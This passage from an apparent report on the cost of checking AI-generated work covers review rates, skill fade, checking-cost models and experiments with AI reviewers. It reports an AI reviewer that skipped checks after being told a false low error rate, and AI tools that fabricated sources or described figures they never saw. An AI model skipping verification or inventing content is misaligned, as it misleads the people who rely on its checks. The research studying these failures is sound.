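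He and colleagues studied one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but other records show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Throughout the period, another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects active throughout. It had been only about 50% before such agents existed, so these developers already had less review than others. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests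 written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

Hiring more reviewers may only move the bottleneck. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. Its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9%. The average load per chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. A consulting firm could similarly hire ten junior fact-checkers and leave one partner to settle every disputed claim.

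### Losing the skill to check

If software does most of the checking for long enough, reviewers may no longer be able to do it when the software fails. Gan and Gan modelled this problem mathematically. In their model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker, and decides in each period how much routine work people should still do by hand. Practice is expensive, but skill fades without practice or training, and people have to find errors alone when the checker is unavailable or the work falls outside what it can handle.

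The model borrows a measure called d′ ("d-prime") from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance along a normal curve. A reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate, and the second term corrects for that. In the model, the contributions of different sources of evidence add up once d′ is squared:

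d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

As the total grows, each extra unit of skill is worth less. Take basic evidence of 0.25, human skill of 2.46 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which are all values from the model. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, one more unit of skill raises detection from about 72% to 79%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it raises detection from 99.6% to 99.7%. An organisation with the strong checker therefore has little reason to pay for practice, even if its managers know that skill will fade. Gan and Gan calculate what happens after a long period in which the checker works:

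| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These simulated results depend on the chosen costs and rates of forgetting, so they do not predict that a real team would fall to 21.5%. The strong checker is still the better choice on average, because over a long run of good and bad periods an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weak checker. But during failures alone, an organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% with the weak one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the organisation checks during a failure and whether the work can wait.

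Retraining people after a failure does not solve the problem, because their skill keeps shrinking until the training takes effect. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, skill shrinks by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs a skill level of at least 1 throughout must have about 1.37 when the failure begins (1 ÷ 0.9³).

Gan and Gan's model optimistically assumes that the organisation knows at once when its checker has failed and starts rebuilding skill. A citation checker that meets a new type of legal document might stop flagging errors without anyone noticing, so nobody would start retraining. The model is also pessimistic in treating human skill and the checker as substitutes. Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make expert judgement more valuable, in which case the incentive to neglect practice may disappear.

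The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centres introduced AI to help spot adenomas. Gan and Gan report that the adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, so it can't show that the doctors had lost skill. They may have made less effort without the tool, or the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after it was introduced. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so it would also fall if fewer patients had any. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups on the same cases without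 AI.

Gan and Gan summarise a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. They also cite evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their physical control of the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. This is a bad sign for fact-checking, which is almost entirely mental. However, these studies did not test people on comparing claims with documents, a skill that may fade more slowly because people use much of it whenever they read carefully.

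### Remedies

Good evidence supports short breaks as a remedy for fading attention, at least in watch-keeping tasks. Misses that occur because targets are rare have proved harder to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be a short practice session on a draft full of known errors before the real work starts.

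There is weaker evidence that planting a few errors in real drafts makes people more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen each case. A manager would also have to plant many errors to make them common, and someone would have to remove every one before the report goes out.

Planted errors are more useful for measuring the detection rate. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is about 70%. If the same reviewer also found 21 real errors, there were probably about 30 in total, and the reviewer missed about nine. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Gan and Gan advise counting false alarms as well, and testing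 people with and without their usual software.

The pattern of misses could also help to show which problem a team has. The matches below follow from the research on each cause, but nobody seems to have tested them on people who check reports:

| Where reviewers miss planted errors | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Late in long sessions | Fading attention | Short breaks or a change of task |
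| In kinds of error they seldom meet | Rarity | Practice on drafts with many errors, with feedback |
| In claims that the software passed | Automation bias | Judging claims before seeing the software's verdict |
| On days with many reports | Too little time | Fewer reports per reviewer, or agreed priorities |

When reviewers are short of time, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside output targets. They also advise deciding in advance what can go through without human review; otherwise, that decision falls to whichever reviewer is busiest.

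Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy for loss of skill, and some industries already require similar practice. Under US rules, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take a test every year. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest a comparable minimum for checking, based on how many errors reviewers can find unaided rather than on hours worked. Organisations also commonly rotate staff between tasks, but there is no evidence yet on how much rotation or unaided work a fact-checker would need.

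Organisations can also recommend practice and then neglect to follow it up. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often they did.

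## What checking costs and what software can check

Breaks, practice sessions and smaller workloads take up paid working time, so an organisation has to decide how much checking a report is worth. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a way to work this out. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, but gave it up after spending two minutes bandaging his throat.

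Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst has saved 28 more minutes, but somebody else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

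### The price of an escaped error

To compare the two, Lijo divides the time that a tool saves by the extra errors it lets through:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) for each additional error. The tool saves time overall only if correcting each of those errors takes less than ten hours on average.

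Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 increase in the error rate gives a break-even cost of about 47 minutes per error. A wrong recommendation to a client would usually cost more than that, so the consultants would have done better without AI on this task. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants worked faster and produced better work with it.

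Review time also limits how much AI can speed up work. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were good enough to use, the work could go at most 3.6 times faster (404 ÷ 113.5). OpenAI claimed roughly 100 times in its announcement, but that figure counts only the model's time.

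### Checking a brief with nine figures

Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI model drafted short briefs and another reviewed them. Each brief had nine lines, giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours. Both figures were assumptions, and the results show how one AI model behaved, not how people do.

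Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes. Checking none takes no time at first, but each defective draft takes up 600 minutes later. The two options take the same time on average when 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are defective. Above that rate, checking every line takes less time than checking none.

The 4.5% is a rate per draft, so the drafting model's error rate per line has to be much lower. If errors are independent and 0.5% of lines are wrong, about 4.4% of nine-line drafts contain at least one error.

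A reviewer can also check only some of the lines. The expected cost in minutes is then:

3 × lines checked + share of drafts with an error × (1 − detection rate) × 600

Lijo measured the detection rates on 25 drafts for each number of lookups, with one planted error in every draft. If 5% of drafts are defective, the costs are:

| Lines checked | Detection rate | Cost of checking (minutes) | Cost of escaped errors (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
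|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| One | 32% | 3 | 20.4 | 23.4 |
| Three | 48% | 9 | 15.6 | 24.6 |
| All nine | 100% | 27 | 0 | 27 |

Checking one line takes the least total time here, although it misses two thirds of the errors. The time is low because the AI reviewer chose well which line to check. A line picked at random would have exposed the error only 15% of the time, and the total would then have been 28.5 minutes, more than for a full check. Some planted figures belonged to another company in the brief, so the same number appeared twice, which gave the reviewer a clue. It caught 89% of these errors across all the tests with at least one lookup.

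A single lookup has to find at least 20% of errors to cost no more than a full check. The observed rate was 32% (8 of 25 drafts), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 54%, so the advantage of a single lookup is uncertain.

The full check also looks better in this table than it would in most offices, because every figure had one exact line to compare it with and the AI reviewer found all the planted errors when it checked every line. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the whole article found about 74% of the false answers. At that detection rate, a full check of nine lines would come to 34.8 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for no check. It would save time only if more than about 6% of drafts were defective.

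### How the stakes change the answer

The next table keeps the share of defective drafts at 5% and changes only the cost of an escaped error:

| Cost of an escaped error | No check (minutes) | One line (minutes) | Three lines (minutes) | All nine lines (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 5 | 10.6 | 27 |
| 10 hours | 30 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 27 |
| 20 hours | 60 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 27 |
| 100 hours | 300 | 207 | 165 | 27 |

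With these detection rates, not checking takes the least time overall if an error would waste less than about three hours. Checking one line is best if an error would waste between about three and twelve hours, and checking everything is best above that. An internal note that a colleague can correct in a minute may not need checking, but a report that a ministry will publish almost certainly does.

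Deloitte's Australian report shows roughly how much errors can cost at the upper end. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, equivalent to about 490 hours of work at an assumed A$200 an hour, not counting any damage to its reputation. Looking up all 140 entries in the report's references would have taken seven hours at three minutes each, which is enough time to find out whether a book exists but not to read it. Checking every such report this way would save money on average if more than about 1.4% of them had errors as expensive as these.

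### What happens as drafts improve

Many documents don't divide neatly into lines. For these, Lijo borrows a formula from wartime research on searching for targets. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If an escaped error costs c minutes and a repair costs R, checking pays only when the share of defective drafts, q, is above a threshold:

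q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Above this threshold, the optimal checking time is κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%.

A reviewer who follows the formula checks less as the drafts improve, which keeps the share of finished documents containing an error at 0.85%. If the share of defective drafts falls from 10% to 5%, the reviewer saves about three and a half minutes per draft, but clients see no fewer mistakes. A better drafting model therefore speeds up the work but does not make the finished documents more accurate until the drafts are good enough to go out unchecked.

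Making errors easier to find improves the finished work. If a page reference for every figure cut the average search from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%, and half as many errors would remain in the finished work. These predictions come from a model that assumes at most one error per draft, and nobody has tested them on people.

Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the drafts too much. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the AI reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer then checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, it never skipped the check and no errors got through. Under the assumed time values, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

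Warning the reviewer did not solve the problem. In another version, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing. Lijo also cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which removing misleading descriptions restored detection but warning the model about them did not. Organisations that use AI reviewers should probably leave statements like "this tool is 97% accurate" out of the reviewers' instructions.

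Overestimating the error rate wastes less time than underestimating it. In Lijo's formula, a reviewer who assumes a tenth of the true rate loses about 33 minutes per draft overall, while one who assumes ten times the true rate loses about seven.

### When the recipient has to check

The calculation so far assumes that the same party spends the time on checking and loses the time to errors. In practice, an author who skips the check saves 27 minutes, and someone else loses the ten hours if the draft is defective. Suppose the author of the nine-line brief bears only one of those ten hours. A full check is then worth the author's time only if more than 45% of drafts are defective (27/60), but it is worth the organisation's time if more than 4.5% are (27/600).

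Checking also takes more time in total when the readers do it. If the author sends the brief to five colleagues and each of them checks all nine lines, they spend 135 minutes on work the author could have done in 27. If each colleague assumes that the author or another colleague has already checked the brief, nobody checks it.

Some recipients do catch the error. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, a professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing, used an AI tool to polish a scientific paper, and the tool added a fabricated source. The journal about to publish the paper asked him about the reference. Topaz leads a team that develops AI for healthcare, so he presumably knew about the risk.

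In a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% had received low-effort AI content, often called "workslop", at work in the previous month, according to Financial Planning's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review*. They spent nearly two hours on each instance, checking information and correcting mistakes that the sender should have dealt with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per person, based on the employees' salaries and how much time the employees thought they had spent. These figures are rough, because people may overestimate the time they lose to an irritating colleague and can only report the bad content they noticed.

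Companies can hold the author or a named reviewer more responsible for errors. Deloitte-HKU Lab's *The Verification Shift* (2026) argues that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve whatever they receive, so firms should hold them to account for errors that clients or auditors later find. It also warns against leaving the work to junior staff, because a reviewer has to understand a document well enough to challenge it. Checking therefore costs more than the hours alone suggest, since senior staff have the least time to spare. The article is a short opinion piece without data, but it fits the experience of Deloitte, which shares the lab's name.

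### Survey figures on hours and losses

Several software companies have published estimates of how long employees spend checking AI output. BriefGlance's *AI Productivity Promise a Myth?* (2026) reports on a survey by Foxit, a document software company, of 1,400 people in Britain and the United States. According to TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*, executives said AI saved them 4 hours and 36 minutes a week but they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users reported saving 3 hours and 36 minutes and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes checking, a net loss of 14 minutes.

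Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, found that nearly 40% of the time AI saved was spent correcting, rewriting and checking. Glean, which sells office AI tools, says workers spend 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, but this includes supplying missing context and repeating requests.

All these figures are people's own estimates, which are too rough to show whether a difference of 15 minutes a week is real. Lijo notes that in a study by the research organisation METR, software developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The three companies also have products to sell to organisations disappointed with their current AI tools.

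Two other widely repeated claims are that employees spend 4.3 hours a week checking AI output and that AI hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion in 2024. Neither can be traced to a study with a published method.

*AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year*, by the marketing agency Four Dots, gives two sources for the 4.3 hours. Its table credits Forbes and AllAboutAI, a website about AI tools, while its text refers to a cost analysis by the research firm Forrester. Four Dots, which sells a service in which AI models check each other, adds that its own team spent about as long. Foxit's figure of 4 hours and 20 minutes also rounds to 4.3 hours, but it was the average for executives only, and nothing connects it to the older references.

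*The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, May 2025) credits the $67.4 billion figure to the website AllAboutAI, as does Four Dots. Neither explains how the sum was calculated or which kinds of loss it includes. By August 2026, AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, had repeated the figure in an article on why accountants should review AI content, attributing it to "multiple studies". Neither figure belongs in a calculation of what checking costs until somebody publishes the method.

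### The case for less human review

The accuracy of Lijo's drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, is an argument for less review. The model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo had to plant the wrong figures. The true share of defective drafts is therefore very probably below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. When the AI reviewer checked 20 of the drafts in full, it found nothing to correct. Having one model draft and another review cost 2.2 times as much as giving the whole job to the stronger model, took 3.2 times as long and was no more accurate.

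Software can also take over checks that would otherwise need a person. It can look up every reference in a report, as GPTZero's does, and leave a person only those it cannot match. AI reviewers are also cheap. The more than 500 sessions in Lijo's experiment would have cost $9.27 in total at list price, or less than two cents each. The cost model assumes that a person spends 3 minutes on each lookup. If software does the lookups, checking every line is worthwhile even when errors are extremely rare.

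Human review may also make things worse. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can give false assurance. People may be more willing to rely on output they know a person has checked, even though people are often poor at this kind of checking. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all code changes received human approval without a comment. A client who heard only that a person had approved every report might reasonably open fewer of the sources, and the organisation would then have paid for a review that left its clients less careful than before.

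This objection is strong when nobody measures how well the review works. It is weaker when an organisation plants errors and counts how many its reviewers find, because it can then tell its clients how reliable the approval is. Removing the reviewer also leaves the errors in the draft, unless something else finds them.

An organisation must check many drafts in full before it can justify skipping the check on grounds of accuracy. Lijo calculates that about 67 correct drafts in a row are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 4.5% of drafts are defective. That is the threshold when a missed error takes up ten hours. If it takes up 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.45%, and the organisation needs about 670 correct drafts in a row. The drafts must also be of the same kind, since a model that copies nine figures from company accounts perfectly may still get a legal argument wrong.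 Even Lijo's 140 briefs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only 20 sets of filings.

### What AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers do much worse when they have to find problems in a long document. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two openly available AI models review them. A reader could detect every error because the text or a figure still contained evidence contradicting it. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to compare the numbers and figures with the text.

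In an ordinary review, neither model detected when a paper reported a trend in the wrong direction. The models found fewer errors and gave higher scores when they were given the papers' figures as well as the text. When they were given only the text, half of the reviews still described figures that the models had not been given. The models also gave scores of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers had given the clearest rejections an average of 3.4.

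The two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, were old by 2026, and newer ones would probably find more errors. Alharbi also did not measure how many of the same errors human reviewers would find. Lijo's reviewer was much newer, but the task may be the larger difference. The reviewer only had to check nine figures, using a tool that showed the matching line in the accounts. Whenever it opened a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the figure. All 16 errors it missed in the tests of misplaced trust were in briefs where it never opened such a line. The practical lesson is to give an AI reviewer a list of claims with the source for each, and to record which sources it opened, instead of asking for its opinion of the report.

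Another risk is that the drafting and reviewing models make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewing model finds 80% of errors when it judges independently, but half of the drafter's errors come from something both models get wrong. If the reviewer misses all of those, its detection rate falls to 40%. Neither Lijo nor Alharbi measured this. Lijo's drafter and reviewer came from the same company, but the errors were planted rather than made by the drafter.

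Even if models from different companies rarely invent the same false information, as Four Dots claims, they can copy the same false source. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all did this with EY's report on loyalty schemes. Three models that agree because they relied on the same false source provide no more evidence than one. Using models from different developers can still help where their weaknesses differ. In ordinary reviews, Pixtral found 20 to 36% of the altered numbers in Alharbi's papers, while Qwen found hardly any.

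### Who answers for the report

Even a very accurate AI reviewer cannot apologise to a client, repay a fee or lose a licence. Deloitte-HKU Lab argues that AI can support checking but cannot replace human responsibility for the result, especially in strategy and policy, where correctness partly depends on judgement. Courts already hold lawyers responsible for the filings they sign.

The responsible person doesn't have to check every claim. A partner who signs a report could leave checking all its web addresses to software, just as partners already leave arithmetic to a spreadsheet. But the partner has to know which checks took place, how reliable they are and which claims nobody has opened a source for. Without that knowledge, the signature would give the false assurance that Green describes.

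### A division of work

The evidence supports giving software the checks that it can repeat cheaply on every claim, and saving people's time for questions of meaning and importance:

| Question | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited works exist? | Looks up every reference | Search by hand for those without a match |
| Do the figures and quotations match the source? | Compares each one with the cited passage | Check the mismatches and a sample of the rest |
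| Does the source support the claim? | Finds the passages to read | Read them and decide |
| Is anything important missing? | May suggest omissions, but with little evidence of reliability | Compare the report with the request and the main sources |
| Can the report go out? | Lists which checks are complete | A named person decides and answers for the result |

False alarms take up some of the time that software saves. If an AI reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the sound claims in a report with 60 claims, a person has about six extra claims to check. At three minutes each, that takes 18 minutes, compared with three hours for checking all 60 by hand. The saving is worthwhile only if the software also catches most of the actual errors, so people must also check a sample of the claims it passed. If they keep finding errors in that sample, they have to do the software's checking themselves again.

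People should decide which claims matter, not the software. Before seeing any flags, a reviewer can mark the claims that a decision depends on, then open the source for each one whatever the software reports. In the imaginary hospital's staffing report, these would include the claims that 31% of nurses might leave and that only 412 of 1,870 answered the survey. The reviewer can leave the survey's date to the software, unless somebody plans to compare the survey with last year's.
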